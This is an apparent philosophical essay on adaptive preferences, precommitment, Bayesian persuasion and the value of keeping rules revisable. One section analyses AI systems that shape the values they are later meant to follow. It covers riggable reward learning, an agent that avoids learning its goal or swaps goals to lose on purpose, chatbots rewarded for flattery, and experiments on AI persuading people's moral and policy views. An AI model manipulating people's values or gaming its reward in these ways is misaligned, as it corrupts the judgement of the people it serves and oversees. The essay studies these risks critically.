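In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some ripe grapes declares them too green. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. In *Sour Grapes* (2016 edition), he uses it to question the utilitarian view that society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his not wanting them is a weak reason to exclude him.

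The preface to that edition contains two objections, based on Elster's argument, to making preference satisfaction the aim of policy. If people's preferences adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so this aim can't help anyone choose between policies. And satisfying an adapted preference doesn't seem good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

La Fontaine's fox has a false belief about the grapes, and one taste would correct it. Another fox might stop wanting grapes without believing anything false about them. The second fox is harder for an option-value model to handle, because no further information would change his mind. People who grow up under a permanent rule might likewise know everything about its effects and approve of it only because they have never had an alternative.

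Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses Elster's distinction between thin and broad theories of rationality. A thin theory takes preferences and feasible options as given, as economists usually do, while a broad theory also examines whether beliefs and preferences are rational. Judging outcomes by a person's later values requires only the thin theory, and the contented fox counts as rational under it.

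Discounting every adapted preference would be too strict. Someone who gives up hope of becoming a dancer may come to love teaching, and may still endorse the change after reflecting on how it happened. An assembly could count only preferences that people would endorse in this way. That would exclude some cases of resignation, but people's views about which influences are acceptable can adapt too. For example, people raised to think that tradition is the best teacher will probably endorse the values they learned from it.

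### Experiences that change both knowledge and preferences

Some choices give a person information she can't get in any other way and also change her preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls the experiences they lead to "transformative". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches someone what it is like and also changes such things as her core preferences and life goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the new knowledge with durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can learn from other people's descriptions. Becoming a parent is the usual example of a choice that also changes preferences.

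In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues (2024) propose a way to detect the new knowledge. They trained a simulated agent to find its way around a two-dimensional world, then moved it to either a larger two-dimensional world or a three-dimensional one. They compared its adaptation time with that of an otherwise identical agent whose earlier knowledge they had scrambled. If the first agent adapts no faster, the experience counts as transformative in the sense that concerns knowledge. They treat this as a matter of degree and a common sign of transformation, not a definition. The test measures how useful old knowledge is for reaching goals, so it doesn't show whether the goals themselves have changed for the better.

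In an option-value model, tasting durian is just a case of dependent learning, where a person has to act to get the information. A bite commits her to little, and she can use what she learns to decide whether to buy the fruit. A new parent also learns something she could only learn by acting, but she may then judge her life by preferences that parenthood gave her. If she says she is glad she had a child, her answer may reflect a discovery, a change in her preferences caused by parenthood, or both, and the answer alone doesn't show how much of each.

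The same difficulty arises for lawmakers. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, consider the proposal to assess legal interventions by whether they make people better off in their own judgment. They find that this test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever way the choice went. They think a measure of welfare might settle such cases, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the alternatives can be compared. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, add that people can't fully anticipate how such experiences will change what they care about, which limits collective as well as individual planning. The assembly's list of possibilities may therefore omit some of the values its successors will hold.

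### Lock-in followed by adaptation

Suppose now that everyone who grows up under a permanent rule will come to approve of it and value it at +10, whether or not it is right. If the rule is revisable, people will discover whether it is right, as in the original example.

| | Present standard | Later standard |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, values unaffected | 2 | 2 |
| Permanent, everyone comes to approve | 2 | 10 |
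| Revisable, perfect discovery | 6 | 6 |

By the later standard, the assembly should make the rule permanent and let people get used to it. This would be worth 10, which exceeds the value of even perfect discovery. Permanence is still worth only 2 by the present standard, because people's approval doesn't make the rule right.

This can happen even when adaptation is incomplete. If each person who would otherwise have disliked the rule comes to like it with probability a, permanence is worth 2 + 8a by the later standard, which exceeds 6 once a is above one half. Averaging the two standards, as Pettigrew proposes, gives only partial protection, because with complete adaptation permanence still scores higher once the later assembly has more than half the weight.

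The result is even stranger for rules that are probably wrong. If the assembly's credence in the rule were only 0.1, making it permanent would be worth −8 by the present standard and still 10 by the later one, while leaving it revisable would be worth 1 by either standard. By the later standard, the apparent gain from making the rule permanent therefore increases from 4 to 9 as the rule becomes less likely to be right.

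The later standard gives these results because it scores the permanent rule by the values of people whom that rule has shaped, and the revisable rule by the values of other people. The fairness argument for the later standard assumed that later people would have the same values whichever option the assembly chose. Here, the assembly's choice of rule also determines whose values are used to score it.

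One remedy is to have the same people judge both options, such as those who would exist under the revisable rule. Permanence is then worth 2 again. But living under a revisable constitution also shapes people, perhaps by leading them to think that everything should be open to revision, so these judges aren't neutral either. If people raised under a permanent ban on the rule would come to value its absence at +10, the ban would score as high as the permanent rule. The later standard would then favor entrenchment without determining whether to entrench the rule or the ban, which is Elster's first objection.

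The present standard avoids this by keeping today's credences fixed. As under drift, it can still give approval some weight, and for some decisions approval is nearly all that matters. If a country adopts a new flag and everyone grows fond of it, the choice is a success even if they would have grown equally fond of another. For a rule about torture, approval counts for much less. It also isn't evidence that the rule is right, because the assembly expects its successors to have credence 1 in the rule whether or not it is right. The assembly's own credence is 0.6, so the change fails even the expectation form of Reflection.

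### When to bind later people

If an assembly foresees that its successors' values will change for bad reasons, it may want to prevent them from making the decision. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz showed how a similar wish can arise within one person who learns nothing new.

Suppose Ben gives pleasure now a weight of 1, pleasure a year away 0.5 and pleasure two years away 0.4. Next year he can spend his savings on something that brings him 10 units of pleasure, or keep them one more year for 15. Today he values spending at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and saving at 0.4 × 15 = 6, so he plans to save. A year later he values spending at 10 and saving at only 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so he spends. All his expectations were correct, and only the date has changed. Strotz proved that people in his model will always stick to their plans only if they discount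 the future at a constant rate. Shefrin (2025), in a survey of this field, notes that economists who speak of changing utility functions usually mean that people appear to change their minds in such ways.

Strotz describes two sensible responses. Ben can precommit, either by removing the option to spend or by arranging a penalty for spending. By today's weights, precommitting is worth up to 1 to him. Alternatively, he can accept that he will disobey some plans and choose the best of those he will follow. An assembly taking the second approach might draft a weaker rule that its successors will want to keep.

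Strotz used the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, as an epigraph. Elster later named his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* after the same episode. The episode fits the assembly's problem better than Ben's case does, because Ulysses expects an outside party to change what he wants.

Suppose that if the rule is revisable, a campaign has probability k of getting the later assembly to repeal it, whether or not repeal is right. Otherwise the later assembly discovers the truth. By the present standard, a revisable rule is worth 6(1 − k), and a permanent rule is worth 2, assuming permanence prevents the campaign from having any effect. The permanent rule is better only if k is above two thirds. If k is 0.8, for example, it is better by 2 − 1.2 = 0.8.

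The threshold is high because binding also prevents discovery. Strotz left risk and uncertainty out of his analysis to keep his main issue clear, so a person in his model who binds himself never gives up the chance to learn that his plan was mistaken. By binding, however, the assembly gives up 4 whenever its successors would have discovered the truth.

Making repeal harder can work better than banning it. Suppose k is 0.5 and the assembly requires a two-thirds majority for repeal. Suppose this requirement blocks three quarters of the repeals that a campaign would cause, but also a quarter of those that follow from real discovery. The rule is then worth 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 5 without an effective campaign and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 with one. The average is 3.25, compared with 3 for a rule that a simple majority can repeal and 2 for a permanent one. This advantage depends on the requirement blocking bad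 repeals more often than good ones.

Ulysses also had advantages that a constitutional assembly lacks. He knew what the Sirens' song did to sailors, and his crew could untie him once the ship had passed. The assembly may only know that its successors will disagree with it, which it should expect whether they will be corrupted or will correct its mistake. If it binds them and they adapt and come to approve, an error will be harder to notice, because their disagreement would have been one sign of it.

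### Persuasion with true evidence

A campaign that gets a rule repealed regardless of the rule's merits fails the tests for learning, but influence can also work entirely through good evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate the case but must report the full result truthfully. The judge, who wants to reach the right verdict, initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

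An investigation that always found the truth would lead to conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with one that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The probability that the defendant is guilty and incriminated is then 0.3, and the probability that the defendant is innocent and incriminated is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. An incriminating result leaves the judge at even odds, which is enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 per cent of the time. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and she updates correctly.

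This is possible because Bayes' rule requires only that the average of the judge's possible later credences equal her present one, as it does here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor can choose how to spread those credences around the average, so he puts as many cases as possible at the lowest credence at which she convicts. She gains nothing from his work, because she gives the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

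The assembly's successors could be in the same position. Suppose the rule is revisable and the later assembly starts with a credence of 0.6 that the rule is right. Without more evidence, the assembly will keep it. A party that wants repeal, such as a ministry, a newspaper owner or an AI system that many people consult, designs the only inquiry. It chooses a design that always produces a report against the rule if the rule is wrong, and does so with probability 2/3 if the rule is right. An inquiry might work this way if it searched hard for people the rule had hurt and hardly at all for people it had helped. Every report would still be accurate about what the inquiry found.

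| | Rule is right | Rule is wrong | Credence in the rule after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report against the rule | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Report for the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

A report against the rule leaves the later assembly indifferent between keeping and repealing it. We assume, as Kamenica and Gentzkow do, that the assembly then does what the party wants. It repeals the rule with probability 0.8, though the rule has only a 0.4 chance of being wrong, and half of the repeals remove a rule that is right. Revisability is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as with no learning, so quasi-option value falls from 4 to zero.

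The result doesn't depend much on how the assembly breaks ties. If the party designs its inquiry so that a hostile report leaves the credence at 0.49, the later assembly will strictly prefer repeal after such a report. Under this design, it will repeal the rule about 78 per cent of the time, and revisability will be worth about 2.16.

These successors pass every test for learning. Their average later credence is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, as the expectation form of Reflection requires. The conditional form also holds, since the rule is right in half the cases where they end up with credence 0.5 and in all the cases where they end up with credence 1. They also satisfy Huttegger's postulate, because their decisions are no worse than they would have been without the reports.

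The tests compare what people decide after receiving evidence with what they would have decided without any. By that comparison, the party did no harm. But a neutral inquiry would have made revisability worth 6, so if the party's inquiry replaced it, the assembly has lost 4. A party that wanted to keep the rule could cause the same loss by preventing any inquiry. Choosing a more sympathetic party may not help, since Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce how much information is communicated.

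Little (2023), in an overview of formal work on persuasion, covers models in which the listener understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. Real listeners may do worse. If the later assembly wrongly assumed that the inquiry was neutral, the party could design one that always reported against the rule. The assembly would then repeal the rule every time, and revisability would be worth nothing. Correct updating prevents this and keeps the value of revisability from falling below 2, but it doesn't protect the other 4, which depends on who chooses the evidence the assembly sees.

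## AI systems that influence the values they are meant to follow

Suppose the assembly leaves its rule revisable and relies on an AI system to carry out whatever people eventually decide. Until the review, the system answers questions about the rule, summarises evidence for officials and discusses moral worries with anyone who raises them. At the review, it infers from votes, surveys and its own conversations what people now value, and acts on the result. The assembly hopes this arrangement provides option value, because the system isn't tied to today's views. But the system will have been advising these people for years, so it can influence the values it is later instructed to follow.

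The campaign and the ministry in the earlier examples wanted a particular verdict, but an AI system can sway the verdict even if nobody wants it to. If developers train it to satisfy whatever values people hold, and some values are easier to satisfy than others, it will score better when people hold the easier ones.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an AI that learns its goal while pursuing it. The goal is a reward function, which scores every complete course of events. A learning process gives each candidate reward function a probability, based on everything the AI has done and observed.

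The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on background facts, which the AI's actions can reveal but not change. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is a complete history of actions and observations, and the sum runs over the environments μ that the AI might be in. The process is unriggable if the AI's policy makes no difference to the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. This has to hold from every point in the history onwards. The average is then a martingale, as in the expectation form of Reflection.

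In their main example, a child will adopt whichever career goal a parent recommends, and chooses which parent to ask. The banker goal is easy to satisfy and will bring a reward of 10, while the doctor goal will bring 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't affect, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent independently has an even chance of recommending either career, the odds are the same whomever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can in effect choose a goal by choosing whom to ask.

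Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a weaker sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions. An AI would have the same best policy under both. In the example of the independent parents, though, the counterpart requires a strange reward function. If both parents would say "banker", the child's reward function has to be one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. As with Huttegger's theorem about conditioning, the learning in the counterpart may be a mathematical artefact.

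An unriggable process can therefore still go badly wrong. Suppose the assembly's AI can either report an honest inquiry or substitute a random verdict that favours the rule 60 per cent of the time. The expected verdict is the same, so the process is unriggable. But the random verdict is equivalent to the drift case, and it cuts the value of revisability from 6 to 1.2. Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which the AI has a reason to interfere in this way. A coin toss will decide whether it plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that if it plays white, its goal is for black to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the AI makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

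A riggable learning process can lead an AI to accept a certain loss on every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father, even though asking her is worse under both the banker and the doctor goals. An AI that follows its best policy in an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept one.

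Simulated robots also learned to act on a small grid with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other, and a mother and father they could ask in separate squares. The mother's answer counted as the correct one. When a robot could predict that she would say "banker", it still asked her before taking the money, which reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents would say "doctor", the robot asked neither, so its goal stayed undecided, and it took the money. ItScored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct goal, when it could have earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the robot asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but earned 2.45, compared with 5.0 for a robot that asked the mother.

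The robot that avoids asking is the most worrying for option value. An assembly that keeps a question open to learn more gains nothing if the system in charge scores higher by its own measure when nobody learns the answer. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The assembly can't simply remove this freedom to revise, because that freedom is what it wanted to protect.

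### Eight standards for judging an AI's influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the person as well as the AI in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, an action can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", meaning her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can score differently under different cognitive states.

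In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob wants to never see such material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants to always see it, even if he were to stop being one. If the AI's score at each step comes from Bob's reward function at that step, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100. The total becomes positive at the third exposure, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

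Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean to align an AI with someone like Bob.

| Notion | Whose reward function counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections to the influence count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI can lock in early values or make the later person miserable |
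| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been at each time without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how her values develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays at once remains, and the AI is less capable |
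| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function she could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

They conclude that each notion either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also argue that existing training methods resemble some of the riskier notions. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to final reward, because people rate a response after reading it. The chatbot can therefore be rewarded for flattering them or hiding information.

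Shortening the AI's planning horizon would protect Bob, but it wouldn't help with clickbait, which benefits a site immediately and loses its users' trust only later. Suppose the AI instead follows the person's initial values. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, it will keep him that way, and will pull him back if he recovers. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

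The first two notions in the table are versions of the later standard. Initial reward resembles the present standard but omits the uncertainty. An AI that recorded only that today's assembly wants the rule would resist even a repeal that followed from discovery.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. A policy must meet two conditions to pass. First, every reward function the person could come to have must rank it at least as high as the AI doing nothing. Second, no other policy that meets the first condition can be better for one of those reward functions without being worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction passes. In the running example, ParetoUD would also rule out the honest inquiry from which the assembly hoped to learn. If the AI does nothing, nobody learns anything and the assembly keeps the rule, so someone who values the rule at +10 whatever the truth gets 10. If the AI runs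 the inquiry, there is a 0.4 chance of repeal, so that person can expect only 6.

This happens because the model uses the same variable for changes of belief and changes of aim. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, showing that the mathematics of Bob's case also fits a different story in which the influence looks desirable. The formal structure may not show whether the AI is teaching someone or corrupting him.

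### What conversation with AI changes

These models show what an AI could gain by influencing people, but not how easily it could influence them. Recent experiments give some evidence about that, though they measure different things. A conversation can change what someone does, what she thinks about a policy, or what she thinks matters morally, and one of these can change without the others.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, including champion debaters, whom it beat by 4.6 points even though they had picked the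 topics and prepared in advance. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received further coaching.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

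Two smaller studies deal more directly with moral values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas, then discussed them a week later with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. People became more inclined to judge by the kind of reasoning their chatbot used, while their inclination towards the other kind stayed about the same.

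In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, while ratings of acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed the same.

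| What changed | People | Just after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 2,782 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 2,888 at first | 21 pence | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
| Rule-based judgement, gap between groups (Lyu and colleagues) | 124 | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 after two weeks |
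| Consequence-based judgement, gap between groups (Lyu and colleagues) | 124 | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |
| Immorality ratings, towards leniency (Teng and colleagues) | 47 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points after two weeks |
| Immorality ratings, towards strictness (Teng and colleagues) | 26 | 1.3 points | 1.5 points after two weeks |

The policy results are weak evidence about values, because someone can change her mind about a policy in response to new facts while caring about the same things as before. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, so some of the persuasion was presumably learning. But the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and a persuader's share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people suspected it of lying. Listeners like these don't meet the option-value model's requirement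 that later deciders update correctly. Donations are also weak evidence about values, since a person may give once because of a vivid appeal and have the same priorities the next day.

The effect Lyu and colleagues found may have persisted because people had internalised the arguments, as they conclude, or because some participants, who judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, remembered the conclusions they had reached with the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that their effects grew stronger over two weeks, but their tests found no significant change between the second and third ratings. Their chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, which could explain the shift, though they say further checks ruled this out. The conversations had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the acts deserved.

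Even so, both studies show riggability in the sense that matters to the assembly. Groups of people who started out alike ended up with different average judgements depending on which chatbot they talked to. An AI that could choose how to talk to people could therefore determine, within limits, the values it later found them to hold. This doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, since each group may have heard good arguments that the other missed. The longest follow-up found that most of the effect on opinions had gone within months, and neither study of moral judgement measured effects beyond two weeks.

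### The running example with an AI adviser

Suppose that if the rule is revisable, the AI has probability s of determining the later assembly's verdict. If the AI does not determine the verdict, the assembly discovers whether the rule is right. A permanent rule is still worth 2, assuming that permanence leaves the AI nothing to influence. By the present standard, the value of revisability depends on which verdict the AI promotes.

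| The AI pushes towards | Value if the AI decides | Value of a revisable rule | Better than permanent if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishing the rule | 0 | 6 − 6s | s is below 2/3 |
| The opposite of the correct verdict | −4 | 6 − 10s | s is below 0.4 |
| Keeping the rule | 2 | 6 − 4s | s is below 1 |

The first row is the same as for a hostile campaign. Reversal is worse, at 0.4 × −10 = −4, because it repeals the rule when the rule is right and keeps it when the rule is wrong. The chess example shows how an AI could come to prefer reversal, even if that seems far-fetched. If an AI always pushes towards keeping the rule, the worst possible result is the same as under permanence, so in that case revisability never does worse than permanence.

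An AI trained to satisfy the values it finds would push towards keeping the rule. It scores 10 when people like the rule and have it, and 0 when they dislike it and don't have it. It therefore scores 6 on average if it inquires honestly, but 10 if it persuades everyone to like the rule. By the present standard, successful persuasion reduces the value of revisability from 6 to 2. If enforcing the rule lowered the AI's score by more than 10, it would push for abolition instead.

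The last row is reassuring only in comparison with a permanent rule. The assembly still loses up to 4, and it may not notice, because people will have reviewed and confirmed the rule. By the later standard, the revisable rule is worth 6 + 4s, so the outcome even seems to improve as the AI's influence grows. The direction of the AI's influence also affects which safeguards work. Requiring a large majority for repeal would block some of the repeals an AI caused, but it would make things worse if the AI were protecting a bad rule.

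None of the experiments measures s. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. But they had a single adviser that was instructed to persuade them, and they weren't about to take part in a collective decision. In a real debate, the effects of rival advisers might cancel out, and an effect that mostly fades within months matters less if the vote comes years later. On the other hand, an AI that people consult every week can renew its influence, and a shift of a point or two may be enough to decide a close vote. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects.

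### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to make the AI follow values that it can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an AI told to pursue whatever goal is written in an envelope an hour from now, which could write the goal itself. The AI can't influence the goal if it was written an hour ago, or if it's defined as the goal someone would have written had the AI never been switched on. Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable in this last way, by using the result it would have produced if the AI had followed some fixed default policy.

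This restores the assumption of exogenous information, but the two safe envelopes have different drawbacks. Using values written in advance also prevents the AI from acting on anything people learn later, so a revisable rule is worth 2, the same as a permanent one. Using the values people would have had without the AI keeps what they would have learned by themselves but loses what the AI could have helped them learn.

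Suppose the AI's honest help is as useful as the trial in the earlier example and raises the value of revisability from 4 to 5.2. If the AI also has probability s of getting the rule abolished regardless, revisability with it is worth 5.2(1 − s). The repair of ignoring the AI's effect on people prevents this influence but also loses the moral help, which returns the value to 4. It is therefore the better choice only if s is more than about 0.23.

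It is also hard to find out what people would have valued without the AI, because nobody can observe this after almost everyone has consulted the system for years. Those values wouldn't be free of other influences either, since a propaganda campaign would have shaped them whether or not the AI existed. And protecting the source of the values doesn't stop an AI from changing people in order to serve those values. Even without the AI, Derek would have wanted to be a poet, so it would still push him into a life he hates.

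In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and propose to limit how much. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The difference must stay below a maximum at every step, and its total over time must stay within a budget. This approximately restores exogenous information. That could be enough in the running example, because a limit that kept s at 0.2 would leave revisability worth at least 4 in all three cases.

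The limit's formula, though, compares only averages. If the AI replaced honest discovery with the random verdict described above, the measured influence would be zero, although the assembly would lose 4.8. The formula also ignores whether a change is an improvement. If the AI has strong evidence that the rule is wrong, it will expect honest advice to influence people heavily, so the limit stops it just when learning would be most valuable. Kanwal and Tran recognise part of this problem. They say a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence, and that someone has to decide which changes are improvements.

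They add other constraints that address different assumptions. One requires that the AI not increase people's expected factual errors. This supports correct updating but doesn't cover moral disagreement or a misleading selection of true facts. Another requires that people endorse the whole course of events at the end. Someone who has adapted to a bad rule would give that endorsement, so this constraint has the same weakness as the later standard.

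It may be more promising to look at how an influence works than at how large it is. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes of preference from manipulation. They think we should consult people's preferences about which preferences to have (their meta-preferences) and about how their preferences form. Someone might be glad to lose a prejudice, for example, but object to losing it through subliminal messages. They also draw reasons from existing guidance to favour methods that aren't manipulative, serve the person's interests and help her towards her own goals.

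Criteria like these restore correct updating by excluding methods that bypass people's reasoning. The chatbot in the study by Teng and colleagues, which hid its aim of shifting moral ratings, would probably fail them. But telling people about the aim might not weaken the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. The criteria are also guidance rather than a definitive test, and an AI that can change people's preferences can change their meta-preferences too. A party may also engage people's reasoning fully while selecting true evidence to suit its own ends, as in Bayesian persuasion.

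An AI that strictly followed the advice to serve people's existing goals couldn't convince a farmer that hens matter, even with excellent reasons, because that would change his goals. A rule against changing anyone's final goals would protect the shared standard that the option-value model assumes, but it would also forbid much of what moral discussion is for. A more permissive rule would allow changes that people make in response to reasons they can understand and examine. Someone would then have to judge which arguments meet that condition, and the AI shouldn't be the only judge.

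An assembly could also keep some sources of moral judgement that the AI doesn't shape. It could record arguments and votes before the system comes into use, or appoint a citizens' panel to consider the rule without consulting the AI. The panel's verdict would then be exogenous information, and nobody would have to guess what people would have thought without the AI's influence. The panel may judge less well without the AI's help. If it were right 70 per cent of the time, following its verdict would be worth 3 in the running example. If s is above one half, that is better than relying on a public whose AI adviser pushes for abolition, and if s is lower, it is worse.

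The panel would be hard to isolate, because its members read newspapers and talk to friends who use the system. It would still be useful for comparison, as the neutral chatbot was for Teng and colleagues. If the panel rejected the rule while the AI-advised public approved of it, the assembly would have reason to suspect that the AI had made a difference. The assembly wouldn't yet know whether the AI had misled the public or shown people something the panel had missed. It could ask members of the public which arguments had persuaded them, and have them put those arguments to the panel alongside the best replies. The panel would then hear some of the AI's arguments, but it would have time to examine them, and the AI would not control what else the panel heard.

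## How reliable later moral judgement must be for waiting to pay

In the running example, keeping the rule revisable is worthwhile if the citizens' panel is right 70 per cent of the time, but not if it is right only half the time. An assembly that hopes to rely on its successors needs to know how reliable, between these two figures, they must be, and what reason it has to think they will be that reliable.

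### Break-even values

Suppose the later assembly's verdict comes from discovery with probability q and from random drift otherwise. By the present standard, a revisable rule is worth 6 with discovery and 1.2 with drift, so its expected value is 6q + 1.2(1 − q). This exceeds the permanent rule's value of 2 if q is above 1/6.

The assembly could instead ask how often its successors will be right. If they judge correctly with probability r, whether the rule is right or wrong, revisability is worth 0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10, or 10r − 4. This exceeds 2 when r is above 0.6.

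These thresholds are equivalent. An assembly that drifts at random is still right by luck 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time, and a one-sixth chance of discovery raises that to 60 per cent. More generally, let p be the assembly's credence in the rule, G the gain from a right rule and L the loss from a wrong one. Then r has to exceed

max{pG, (1 − p)L} ÷ (pG + (1 − p)L)

The "max" is there because the assembly could also commit permanently to having no rule, which is the better commitment when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. The table compares revisability with the better of the two commitments. Throughout the table, drift leads to repeal with probability 0.4.

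| Change to the example | Value of the better commitment | q must exceed | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Credence in the rule is 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Credence in the rule is 0.8 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Credence in the rule is 0.9 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| A wrong rule costs 5 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| A wrong rule costs 30 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Delay costs 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
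| Delay costs 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

If a right rule gains as much as a wrong one loses, and delay loses nothing, waiting is worthwhile only if successors are more likely to be right than the present assembly thinks it is. If delay loses 4 or more, waiting isn't worthwhile even if successors are infallible.

The threshold for q is higher if the alternative to discovery is worse than random drift, as with the hostile campaign or the AI that reverses correct verdicts.

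All these figures are for successors who act on their own verdict alone. Successors who knew they were only 55 per cent reliable, and who combined their verdict with today's credence of 0.6, would keep the rule whatever they concluded, so being able to revise it would do no harm. The head of the foundation could likewise ignore philosophers who were not reliable enough. But people who have changed their minds rarely give that much weight to what their predecessors thought.

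The assembly should also ask whether its own credence is too high. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that people at each stage of moral change tend to find their own values obviously correct, although many of their ancestors' views disgust them. They conclude that we should be more uncertain about morality than feels natural. If the assembly lowers its credence from 0.9 to 0.7 for this reason, the threshold for r falls to 0.7 and the threshold for q falls to about 0.35.

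How reassuring that is depends on why values changed in the past. If the changes were discoveries, today's assembly probably still holds some mistaken values that its successors could correct. If the changes were drift, today's values are also a product of drift. That is a reason to distrust them, but also a reason not to expect later people's values to be better.

### The case that moral history is discovery

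Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that much of moral history looks like discovery. He thinks liberalism is objectively correct and that societies have been moving towards it for a very long time. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence.

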